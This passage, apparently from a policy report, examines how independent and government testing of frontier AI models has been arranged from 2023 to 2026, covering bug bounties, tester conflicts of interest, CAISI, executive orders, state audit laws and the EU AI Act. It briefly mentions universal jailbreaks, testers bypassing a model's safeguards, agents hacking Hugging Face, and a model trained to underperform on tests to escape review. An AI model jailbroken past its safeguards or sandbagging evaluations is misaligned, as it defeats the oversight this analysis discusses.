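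OpenAI's original bounty rules, from April 2023, put jailbreaks and other problems with what a model says out of scope. This supports Transformer's account of the programme over the full marks that Wang and colleagues gave it. OpenAI reasoned that such problems were not separate bugs that someone could fix directly. It had a point, because an engineer can permanently fix a hole in a login page, while a blocked jailbreak may work again with a few words changed. But that difficulty is a reason to design a different kind of reward rather than exclude jailbreaks from rewards altogether.

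Companies later did so by paying for methods rather than for single bad answers. In August 2024, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a "universal" jailbreak, a single technique that defeats a model's safeguards across many dangerous subjects, and in 2025 it offered up to $25,000. That year OpenAI also offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that got GPT-5 to answer all ten of its test questions about biological and chemical dangers. Meta had also widened its bounty by 2026.

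The newer bounties cover only some of the behaviour that the old ones missed. They concentrate on catastrophic misuse, so someone who finds that a model gives worse medical advice to one group of patients may still get no reward. OpenAI also required people to apply for its biological bounty and sign a nondisclosure agreement. Anyone who joins on those terms is an invited tester, because OpenAI chose them, set the questions and can keep the answers private.

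### Whether a tie has changed a finding

Someone with a tie had an incentive but may not have acted on it. There is no publicly documented case of a financial or personal tie changing an outside AI tester's findings. Neither Bak-Coleman's posts nor the Axios report alleges one.

The nearest thing is METR's own admission that it left some weak and marginal claims out of its report on the four-company pilot.

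There is also some evidence that testers will disagree with the companies they assess. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. During the same assessment, one evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic. METR was evidently still willing to contradict the company in public, but nobody can tell whether it would have gone further without the job talks.

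Bias would be especially hard to spot in that assessment. METR wrote that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were very unsure how to read it. An evaluator who slightly preferred the interpretation more favorable to Anthropic could choose it without falsifying anything, and might not notice the preference.

Medical researchers have made more progress on this question because they can compare large numbers of trials. A Cochrane review that Bak-Coleman links to found that studies of drugs and medical devices reached favourable conclusions more often when the manufacturer sponsored them. AI has too few comparable tests for this kind of analysis. A second team also could not easily check METR's work at Anthropic, because it would need Anthropic's permission to see most of the key evidence.

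## Government access to models before release, 2023 to 2026

Government testers lack some of the ties to developers that critics found among private testers. Taxpayers fund them, so a developer can't cut off their funding, and they can use classified intelligence about weapons and hacking that METR or SecureBio might never see. But the 2023 pledges gave officials no right of access to the models they would need to test.

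### Reports without access

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, three months after the pledges. Section 4.2 required developers of the largest models to "provide the Federal Government, on an ongoing basis, with information, reports or records" (quoted in Americans for Prosperity Foundation, *AFPF v. Dept of Commerce*, 2024). These included red-teaming results, training plans and the measures that protected model weights. As issued, the order applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences. Outside researchers thought no model then on sale had reached the higher threshold.

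Commitment 6 let a company withhold findings about dangerous abilities from the public if it thought disclosure would be irresponsible. The order's reporting duty was stronger in this respect because it gave companies no such discretion over what they reported to the government.

But officials could learn less from a report of a test than from access to the model. If Larkfield's three consultants had found that its model would explain how to grow a dangerous bacterium, the order would have required Larkfield to tell the government, even if it had left the finding out of its system card. But the consultants had only two weeks and an early version of the model, and the report could not include anything they had missed. An official who read that the model had refused 50 questions about bacteria would have needed access to the model to rephrase the questions or try them on the final version.

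The order also set no pass mark, so Larkfield could have reported an alarming result and released the model anyway.

Opponents soon questioned the legal basis of the reporting duty. In November 2023, the Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a free-market group, asked the Commerce Department for records showing which statute authorised it, and sued for them in January 2024. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* now lists it as defunct. The voluntary pledges outlasted the reporting duty, which was in place for less than fifteen months.

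### Britain's request for the models themselves

The British government asked for access to models. At a summit at Bletchley Park on 2 November 2023, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced that governments and leading AI companies had agreed on a plan to test new models before and after release. Britain's new AI Safety Institute (UK AISI, since renamed the AI Security Institute) would do much of the testing.

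The plan went beyond the July pledges because governments would do some of the testing themselves. But it was not legally binding, and it did not settle how long testers would have access to a model or how deeply they could examine it.

In April 2024, Politico reported that most of the leading companies had not yet let UK AISI test their models before release. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that such testing was a nice idea but very difficult to implement. Two months later, Anthropic wrote in its model card for Claude 3.5 Sonnet that UK AISI had tested a near-final version.

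The plan was too vague to settle whether the companies had broken a promise in the meantime. Sunak had presented it as an agreement, so a reader could fairly expect the next big models to go to the institute first. A company could answer that it had accepted the principle and was still working out how to apply it. The July text had been similarly vague about what counted as an independent expert.

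### The American testing agreements

The Commerce Department founded the US AI Safety Institute in late 2023. In August 2024 it announced research and testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. The agreements gave the institute access to major new models before and after release.

The American and British institutes then jointly tested two models, publishing results on an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and on OpenAI's o1 in December. In the Claude test, the American team bypassed the model's built-in safeguards in most cases. The American institute published this unfavorable result without losing its agreement with Anthropic.

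The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025 and continued its testing. On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. A spokesperson said the earlier partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic were continuing under updated memoranda, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

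*CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, an announcement from CAISI's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes some of the agreements' terms. CAISI can evaluate models before and after release, and developers frequently give it versions with reduced or no safeguards. Staff from other agencies can take part, and some tests can happen in classified settings.

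These terms of access compare well with those given to private testers. ARC could not fine-tune GPT-4 in 2023, and METR saw little more than o3's outputs in 2025. But the announcement doesn't state whether CAISI can fine-tune a model or examine its weights, or how many days it has to test one.

By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased. The total appears to include tests of models already on the market, so it can't be used as a count of pre-release tests.

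Five companies had voluntary agreements with CAISI at that point. Four of them (Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) were among the sixteen signatories of the pledges, and the fifth, xAI, had never signed. NIST wrote that the agreements support "voluntary product improvements", so developers did not have to act on CAISI's findings.

### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an order that made the government's access to models before release more formal. Section 3 of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave several agencies 60 days to complete two tasks.

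First, they had to create a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyber operations, and set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications and protects military networks, decides which models reach that level. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, calls it a significant choice to put an intelligence agency in charge of evaluating commercial AI.

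Second, they had to design a voluntary framework for developers, with three parts:

- A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered.
- It can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
- It can work with the government to choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

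The government's access of up to 30 days therefore comes before the release to partners, which may be some time before the public release. Suppose Larkfield plans to give a covered model to a few banks and power companies on 1 October and to everyone on 15 October. The government could have it from 1 September. But "up to" sets no minimum, so Larkfield could hand it over on 30 September and stay within the terms. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*.

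Larkfield could also decline altogether. Under Section 3(c), the section can't be read as authorizing any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, so the agencies can't use the framework to make a developer wait for permission. Section 3(c) doesn't by itself rule out requiring developers to let officials inspect a model, but the order doesn't require this. Liz Huston, a White House spokeswoman, defended the approach as balancing innovation and security.

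The order is also narrower than the pledges. The July 2023 text listed five areas for red-teaming, including biological weapons and discrimination, while the order covers models based only on their cyber abilities. A model that was mediocre at hacking but could help someone make a nerve agent might never be covered. CAISI's agreements may fill part of that gap because they concern national security risks more broadly. The order does not mention CAISI, although the agencies had to consult the Commerce Department through the director of NIST.

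The section on access requires protection for developers' confidential information and intellectual property, and allows nondisclosure terms. It doesn't require anyone to publish test results.

### How voluntary the access was

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued a separate directive to Anthropic that led the company to suspend worldwide access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), from the nonprofit's lawsuit for records of the new policy, alleges that Anthropic had ninety minutes to comply and that the directive rested on an export-control power that no one had used before to restrict access to an AI model.

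The bureau lifted its controls on 30 June. By then Anthropic had restored Mythos 5 to a limited set of trusted partners, whose names the government has not published. Forlini reported in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) that the government worked with Anthropic to strengthen security before the models returned. The government also worked closely with OpenAI before the company released GPT-5.6 on 9 July. Google said it had given officials early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model.

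A developer that had seen this happen had good reason to volunteer. Ropes & Gray had warned that companies could come to feel obliged to accept the order's review periods and partner lists. Protect Democracy went further and called the result a "secret de facto regulatory regime".

That description is partly persuasive. The directive shows that the government could take a model off the market, which probably made requests for early access harder to refuse. But it used export-control law, not the order, and officials who could shut down a model in ninety minutes still had no general right to test it before release.

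### The unpublished framework

Sixty days from 2 June was 1 August. According to the complaint, an unnamed White House official told Axios on 3 August that the framework was complete but declined to describe its contents. The official reportedly acknowledged that the framework was unclassified but added, "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone."

Reporters gave conflicting accounts of how finished the framework was and whether the companies had seen it. Semafor cited an official who said the agencies had met the deadline. It also cited people familiar with the plans who said Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before a briefing that day. Forlini reported on 4 August that companies including Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI had met officials in Washington to review "the current draft", and that it was unclear whether the framework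 was final.

These accounts may be compatible. Officials could have finished a version by the deadline, shown it to companies a few days later and kept changing it. If the companies had not seen it before the briefing, they had less influence over its terms than over those of the pledges, which they spent two months negotiating. Semafor also reported that the framework would probably resemble the evaluations already under way, so the companies may have recognised most of it.

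The framework left out open models, but The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) reported on 5 August that the administration was considering including them. According to Semafor, companies not at the briefing could face a complicated choice about whether to join a programme whose terms they had not seen.

On 7 August, Protect Democracy requested the records under the Freedom of Information Act, and it sued on 1 September. The request included the text of the framework, the names of the trusted partners and the legal authority for the programme. Its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) argues that the order classifies only the method for deciding which models are covered, not the framework itself. The order's wording supports this, since the word "classified" appears only in the paragraph on measuring cyber abilities.

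On 30 October the government refused to release any records on its AI testing framework. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes an index of the withheld records, which total 30 documents and 60 pages. One is a seven-page file called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the refusal came despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy.

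The date supports the official who said the work was done on time. The reasons for withholding the file are harder to reconcile with what officials had said before. They cited three exemptions:

| Exemption | What it protects | Difficulty in this case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Properly classified national security information | An official had reportedly said in August that the framework was not classified |
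| 3 | Information that another statute requires agencies to keep secret | None apparent from the public description |
| 5 | Privileged communications within or between agencies, such as drafts and legal advice | An official had said the framework was complete, and the companies had a briefing on it |

Agencies might have classified the framework after August, the official might have spoken imprecisely, or the file might be a draft that differs from what the companies saw. But according to the letter, officials could not reasonably separate any part of the 60 pages for release, which is a strong claim about the rules of a voluntary programme.

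### The argument over secrecy

Officials said they were keeping the document private because of national security and because it was still evolving, according to The Daily Signal. The White House also argued that parts of the evaluation legitimately needed protection, TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations* reported.

The security argument for secrecy is convincing for the tests themselves. A hostile government that knew the NSA's threshold would learn something about which cyber abilities worry the NSA most. A developer that knew the questions could train its model to do badly on them, which would keep the model below the threshold and out of the process. SecureBio keeps some of its questions private for a similar reason.

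The argument for secrecy is much less convincing for the procedure than for the benchmark. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, accepted that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but told The Daily Signal, "There is no good reason to hide how the program works." The government could publish how many days officials have a model, how they choose trusted partners and how developers' secrets are protected without revealing any test questions.

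A document can be published while it is still evolving. In 2023, the White House published the July pledges and then a revised version in September, and readers could compare the two.

People with quite different politics objected. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, called it disappointing that the White House had blocked the release of a framework that shapes access to the most advanced models. Sam Hammond, of the Foundation for American Innovation, filed his own request for a copy and argued that the agencies involved had no executive privilege to invoke. Chris McGuire, of the Council on Foreign Relations, objected on X to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology and called the decision "baffling".

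McGuire's phrase describes a framework that is both voluntary and unpublished, so outsiders cannot check whether companies comply with it. A company that breaks a binding rule can end up in court, where others can learn what the rule requires. Even when promises are voluntary, people like Wang and colleagues can score companies against them if they are public, as the 2023 pledges were.

By 26 August, OpenAI had published a 37-page technical report on its agents' hack of Hugging Face the month before, and METR and Redwood Research had published their own analysis of about 1,300 agent transcripts. Protect Democracy also said that independent evaluators wanted to know whether the government's review would catch the same kind of failure, but couldn't find out without seeing the framework.

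Protect Democracy's comparison is awkward for officials because a company that had just had an embarrassing failure told the public more about its own testing than the government did about a programme it considered finished. Protect Democracy does have an interest in making the secrecy sound as serious as possible, and a judge has to weigh its allegations against the government's reasons.

### Doubts about CAISI's own independence

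Until the summer of 2026, CAISI's published reports gave the public some view of government testing. In June, officials told it to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the new order, according to unnamed sources in a Wall Street Journal story described in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. By August, members of Congress were asking why the reports had stopped.

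CAISI also lost two directors. The first was hired and fired within days in April. The next, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The head of NIST has since served as acting director.

In October, the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed a report by The Information. By then the centre was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The officials would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. About six months earlier, before the pause in publication, the commerce secretary had invited both men to help manage the centre.

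A White House official gave The Information an administrative reason: poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to AI decisions. This is plausible, because Executive Order 14409 had spread the work among the Treasury, the NSA and the Department of Homeland Security, and a small unit in another department could easily lose touch with them.

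On 8 November the Associated Press reported that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The story, which ABC News carried as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), relied on two former government officials who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. Some critics feared that the White House might politicise decisions about cybersecurity and biological weapons, or that the centre's findings might be softened to please the industry.

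Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press she hoped for "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" who would serve the public. Others thought a position closer to Trump could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The centre needed the money, as its allocation of $10 million a year was about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

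The doubts about the 2023 pledges concerned companies' control over their testers, whereas critics now worry about political influence. CAISI's staff do not depend on a developer for their pay, but they do depend on politicians, who may want American companies to beat China or may dislike a particular company. A developer that couldn't influence the testers directly might still complain to their superiors.

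An administration angry with a company could also press for a harsh finding, and the public would have no published test to check it against. Neither the Associated Press nor Reuters reported that anyone had altered a result, so the evidence concerns only the opportunity to interfere.

The chain of command changed again within two weeks. On 19 November, *Sean Cairncross out as national cyber director* (Otto, 2026) reported that Cairncross was leaving. Four days later, *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that Clayton, the director of national intelligence, would run the office temporarily while Kirsten Davies awaited Senate confirmation. In October, Trump had already put Clayton in charge of coordinating federal AI policy, with the goal of keeping the United States ahead. If the October plan still holds, some of the country's safety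 testers now answer partly to the official responsible for that goal.

### What the British institute publishes

UK AISI also tests models before release and publishes some of its findings. Its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* described rapid improvement on cyber tasks and gains in biology and chemistry.

The institute also reported that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, a useful finding that reflected poorly on all the developers.

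UK AISI may still withhold some results for security reasons or because of its agreements with developers, and outsiders can't tell how many. But the British example, like the two joint reports of 2024, weakens the argument that governments must keep their findings secret to get early access. Governments can keep the test questions secret and still publish a general finding about a model, just as American crash testers publish how a car performed.

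The arrangements since 2023 differ most in what they gave the public.

| Arrangement | What officials could get | Could the developer refuse? | What the public got |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (2023–25) | Companies' red-team results | No, above the computing threshold | No duty to publish the results |
| Bletchley Park plan (from 2023) | Models before and after release | Yes | Some of UK AISI's findings |
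| US agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic (from 2024) | Major new models before and after release | Yes | Joint reports on two models in late 2024 |
| CAISI agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (2026) | Models before release, often with fewer safeguards | Yes | Public reports paused a month later |
| Executive Order 14409 (2026) | Covered models, up to 30 days before partners | Yes | Neither the framework nor the names of the partners |

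CAISI tested unreleased models from several of the most important developers, sometimes with the safeguards removed. This partly answers critics who doubted in 2023 that the government would see models before the public did. The access went beyond what the pledges required, and officials obtained it without a statute.

The companies still decide whether this access continues. Only Executive Order 14110 imposed a duty, which was to submit results. A developer that ended its agreement with CAISI would lose some goodwill and might fear another directive like the one in June, but it would not break the order. By contrast, European Union law has allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models since August 2026.

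The US government's record on publication has worsened. In late 2024, anyone could read how its testers had got past Claude's safeguards. Two years later, the government's testing body, CAISI, had agreements with more companies but had stopped publishing its research.

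## Later pledges and laws on independent testing

Miller noticed in 2024 that the companies' updates on their pledges never used the word "audit". The word appeared in a new set of promises, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new official term for AI.

The six companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). All but xAI had signed the 2023 pledges. Microsoft and Amazon, which signed those pledges in the first group in July 2023, are not among the six.

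### The accord's outside auditor

The accord commits each company to four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and deployment, covering cyber, biological and chemical dangers and any unintended hacking by the model.
2. An internal team that checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work.
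4. An independent committee of the board of directors, which receives reports from everyone in the first three layers and ensures that the company acts on them.

Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the third layer in full. Each company must "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", who carries out "independent assessments" of whether the controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended". The company chooses its partner, and the clause does not define "independent" or mention payment. "External" rules out employees, but a firm that earned most of its income from the company would still qualify.

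The accord improves on the 2023 pledges in the role it gives outsiders, because its third layer provides for the kind of check that Griffin found missing from them. Its controls also apply during training, whereas the 2023 red-teaming commitment covered only public releases.

But "as intended" presumably means as the company intended. Suppose Larkfield, the imaginary signatory, builds a filter to block requests about five named toxins. An auditor tries all five, finds them blocked, and accurately reports that the control works. A request about a sixth toxin would get through, but Larkfield never intended the filter to stop it.

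The accord is weaker than the 2023 pledges on publication. The outside auditor's findings go to a committee of the company's board, and none of the four layers requires their publication. In the 2023 pledges, the companies promised public reports with some test results. Companies that signed both documents remain committed to publishing those reports, but they don't have to include anything from the new auditor.

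### Deadlines for hiring, none for finishing

The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) gives the schedule the White House published that evening. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to convene the independent board committee.

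The accord sets no deadline for an auditor to finish. Faisal (2026) adds in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that the accord has no clear penalty for missing a deadline and that nobody has defined the "critical areas" the controls should monitor.

The deadlines also come in an awkward order. A company must hire its auditor a month before it needs to have standards for the auditor to apply. An auditor with no standards to apply in January might well help write them, and would then be assessing its own work.

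### Reactions to the accord

The most detailed criticism came from Avani Desai, who has a commercial interest in the issue as chief executive of Schellman, a company that sells accredited assessments of AI systems. In *Schellman CEO*, a Fortune commentary that discloses this connection, Desai (2026) welcomed the accord but objected that it does not define who may conduct an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment through assessments of very different rigour.

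The wording of the third layer supports this, whatever Schellman stands to gain. Desai's proposed remedies deserve more suspicion. They include minimum qualifications for assessors and, "where appropriate", accreditation, and Schellman could expect more business if companies had to hire accredited firms. Other proposals, such as disclosing commercial ties before the work begins and stating what an assessment left out, would constrain Schellman as much as its rivals.

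Critics with no commercial stake mostly objected to the accord's lack of legal force, as most critics of the pledges had in 2023. Trump called the accord "morally binding". A Newsweek commentary argued that morality was a poor way to regulate frontier AI, according to a summary by Newsroom America. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, written for Axios, Basu (2026) summarized the terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves".

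Dario Amodei of Anthropic told reporters the accord was only "a start". The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026) reported that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta also called it a start, one "that the whole industry could come to". His point is fair, since xAI had stayed out of the 2023 pledges and companies that disagree about the risks will sign only what all of them can accept. This also helps explain why the accord lets each signatory choose its own auditor.

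According to the accord, it might eventually make sense to turn its measures into law. Three years after the pledges, the federal government still had no binding rule on outside testing. Even the June executive order gave officials no authority to approve or block a launch, as Tech Times noted in *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). The binding rules have come from American states and the European Union.

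### Illinois

Illinois was the first state to require outside audits of the largest AI developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, in July 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the annual audits do not start until 1 January 2028.

Illinois's AI safety law has developers hire their own auditors. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the law as requiring developers "to retain an independent third party" to audit their compliance, and Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois General Assembly adopted Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) summarises it as a duty to retain an auditor each year. A company that retains an auditor normally also pays it, so the law keeps the arrangement that worked badly among the Gujarat factories.

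Illinois does more to address the other questions. According to the summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), the act sets requirements for the auditor's access and for reporting, keeping and publishing the results. A developer that denied its auditor access would be breaking the law, though this would not have broken the 2023 pledges.

Developers partly control the scope of the audit. Each large developer must write and publish a safety framework that describes how it assesses and responds to catastrophic risks and how it uses third-party evaluations. An audit can establish whether the company followed its framework, but a modest framework is easier to follow than an ambitious one. Nonnecke's 2023 complaint that companies would help develop the test they were graded on applies here too.

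The framework must also address risks from models that a company uses only internally, which the pledges left out. According to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026), large developers will send regular summaries of their assessments of those risks to the state's emergency management agency. Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

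Illinois's audit rule may affect how developers work in other states. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that California, New York and Illinois have together created a de facto national standard, because developers operate in all three. A company is unlikely to build a separate safety programme for each state. But only Illinois requires the audit, so repealing or overriding its law would end the requirement everywhere.

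### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, do not require audits. They require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) identifies the lack of an audit requirement as the notable difference between these laws and the Illinois law.

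California's law requires a large developer's framework to describe how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the effectiveness of its safeguards. When the developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which third-party evaluators took part. A developer could comply by reporting that none did, but readers would then know this, whereas Wang and colleagues had to guess why several signatories of the pledges had said nothing.

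The July 2023 text left each company to judge which models the pledges covered. California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, so someone with the training records can check whether a model is covered.

The law allows redactions to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must describe and justify any redactions as far as those concerns permit, which the pledges did not require, and must keep the unredacted version for five years.

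SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation for large developers. If Larkfield falsely claimed that outside experts had tested the final version of its model, California's attorney general could seek a penalty for the first offence, which the Federal Trade Commission generally cannot do. The provision doesn't require the testing itself to be good.

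Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the move from California and New York's approach to Illinois's as a shift from disclosure to verification. That description is accurate but incomplete, because the company being verified still chooses its verifier.

### The European Union

The EU has two routes to outside testing, and they give the developer very different amounts of control.

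The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but signing it gives developers a recognised way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories that develop the most advanced models promise to appoint qualified independent external evaluators to test those models for systemic risks, meaning dangers on the scale of a whole society.

The code excuses a developer from using outside evaluators in two cases. The first is when its model is similar to, and at least as safe as, one that has already been through the process. The second is when the developer has looked for qualified evaluators early enough, for instance through a public call lasting 20 business days, and found none. The second exception is reasonable while evaluators are scarce, but a company that offers poor terms may attract few applicants.

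The code gives uninvited testers more than any American rule does. After release, developers promise an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, including versions with the fewest safeguards. They also promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against evaluators who follow the rules for reporting flaws, and in most cases not to delay publication by more than 30 business days. This comes close to the two safe harbours that Longpre and colleagues proposed in 2024. Meta refused to sign the code, and xAI signed only its chapter on safety and security.

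The second route does not depend on the developer's choice. Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model itself, either to check compliance when the developer's documents are not enough or to investigate systemic risks. The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the work and demand access to the model through its API or by other technical means, including source code. It has been able to use these powers since August 2026. A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

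Unlike either White House document, the AI Act also defines independence for these experts. They must be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, not just the one they are examining. On a natural reading, that would exclude an evaluator that has received a large investment from a rival lab. AEF-1 calls for evaluators to disclose such a tie but does not forbid it.

However, the Commission needs a reason to open an evaluation under Article 92, and a developer can release a model without waiting for an evaluation. The act also protects trade secrets and contains no general duty to publish what an evaluation finds, so the public might never learn that the Commission had examined a particular model.

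### Bills before Congress

Several proposals would create federal rules. On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the bill would not require evaluators to have a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

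Anthropic's draft would also override some state laws, and the company promised to rewrite that part because the wording was "not precise enough". If the final wording overrode the Illinois audit requirement, fewer developers could be required to hire an evaluator, even though the federal law mentions evaluators.

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal took nearly the opposite approach in the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in September 2025. The bill would require developers of advanced AI to join a Department of Energy testing programme before deployment and hand over model weights on request. Developers that deployed a model without complying would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day. The programme is close to the government body that Blumenthal had preferred to private auditors at the 2023 hearing. Companies would no longer choose their own testers,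 but the testers would answer to politicians.

### The rules side by side

The table compares the 2023 pledges and the rules that followed on the five questions about independence. It leaves out bills that have not passed.

| Rule | Who selects the tester? | Who pays? | What scope? | What access? | What is published? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House pledges (2023), voluntary | Company | Not stated, so the company decides | Five areas of risk; the company sets the depth | None guaranteed | The company's own report, with some test results |
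| White House accord (2026), voluntary | Company | Not stated, so the company decides | Whether the company's controls work as intended | Not stated | Nothing promised; reports go to a board committee |
| Illinois SB 315, audits from 2028 | Company | Company, as the auditor's client | The company's compliance | Set by the act | Set by the act |
| California SB 53, since January 2026 | Company, if it uses one | Company decides | Catastrophic risks, under the company's framework | None guaranteed | Framework, summary of results and extent of outsiders' role |
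| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Company, if it uses one | Company decides | The company's framework | None guaranteed | Framework |
| EU code of practice (2025), voluntary | Company, for tests before release | Not stated; normally the company | Systemic risks | Enough for the evaluation; free access for some outsiders after release | Summaries, where needed to deal with the risks |
| EU AI Act, Article 92, since August 2026 | European Commission | Commission; the act charges the developer no fee | Compliance or systemic risks | Programming interface and other means, including source code | No general duty |

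The rule in the last row is the only one under which somebody other than the company chooses the tester, but it gives the public no right to the findings. No single rule therefore favours independence on all five questions. Since 2023, legislators and officials have improved access and publication but have mostly not changed who chooses and pays the testers.

### Proposals for choosing and paying auditors

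The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) found that a growing number of policymakers, companies and advocates are calling for outside assessment. Their proposals include licensed private verifiers, a single testing body and evaluators embedded in the companies. They differ mainly on how much of the choice to leave to the developer.

Leaving outside testing to the companies has some advantages. A developer knows which testers have the skills it needs, and it will probably show more to people it trusts. METR's access at Anthropic went deeper than anything an American official could have ordered. The science of testing is also young. The Center for Democracy and Technology itself calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that measure what assessors want, and a rule written now might make a bad method mandatory. But a developer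 can help an auditor with all of this without having the power to replace it.

Accreditation would let companies choose their auditors, but only from an approved list. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* expects AI auditors to act like financial accounting firms, but companies pay those firms too. In 2000, Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and about $27 million for other work. Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which restricted the other services auditors could sell to their clients, required independent board members to choose the auditor, and created a body to inspect audit firms.

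The 2026 accord includes one part of that system, the independent board committee. The committee receives the auditor's reports, but the accord doesn't give it the power to choose the auditor.

Inspection matters more than the certificate, as the earlier example of repeat business can show. There, a tester who always reported favourably could expect nine more engagements from a developer, and one who delivered a single adverse report could expect five. Now suppose that an inspector catches a softened report with probability *p*, and that the tester then loses its accreditation and all future work. Softening the report is worth 9(1 − *p*) engagements, so honesty pays better only if

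9(1 − *p*) < 5, which means *p* > 4/9, or about 44%.

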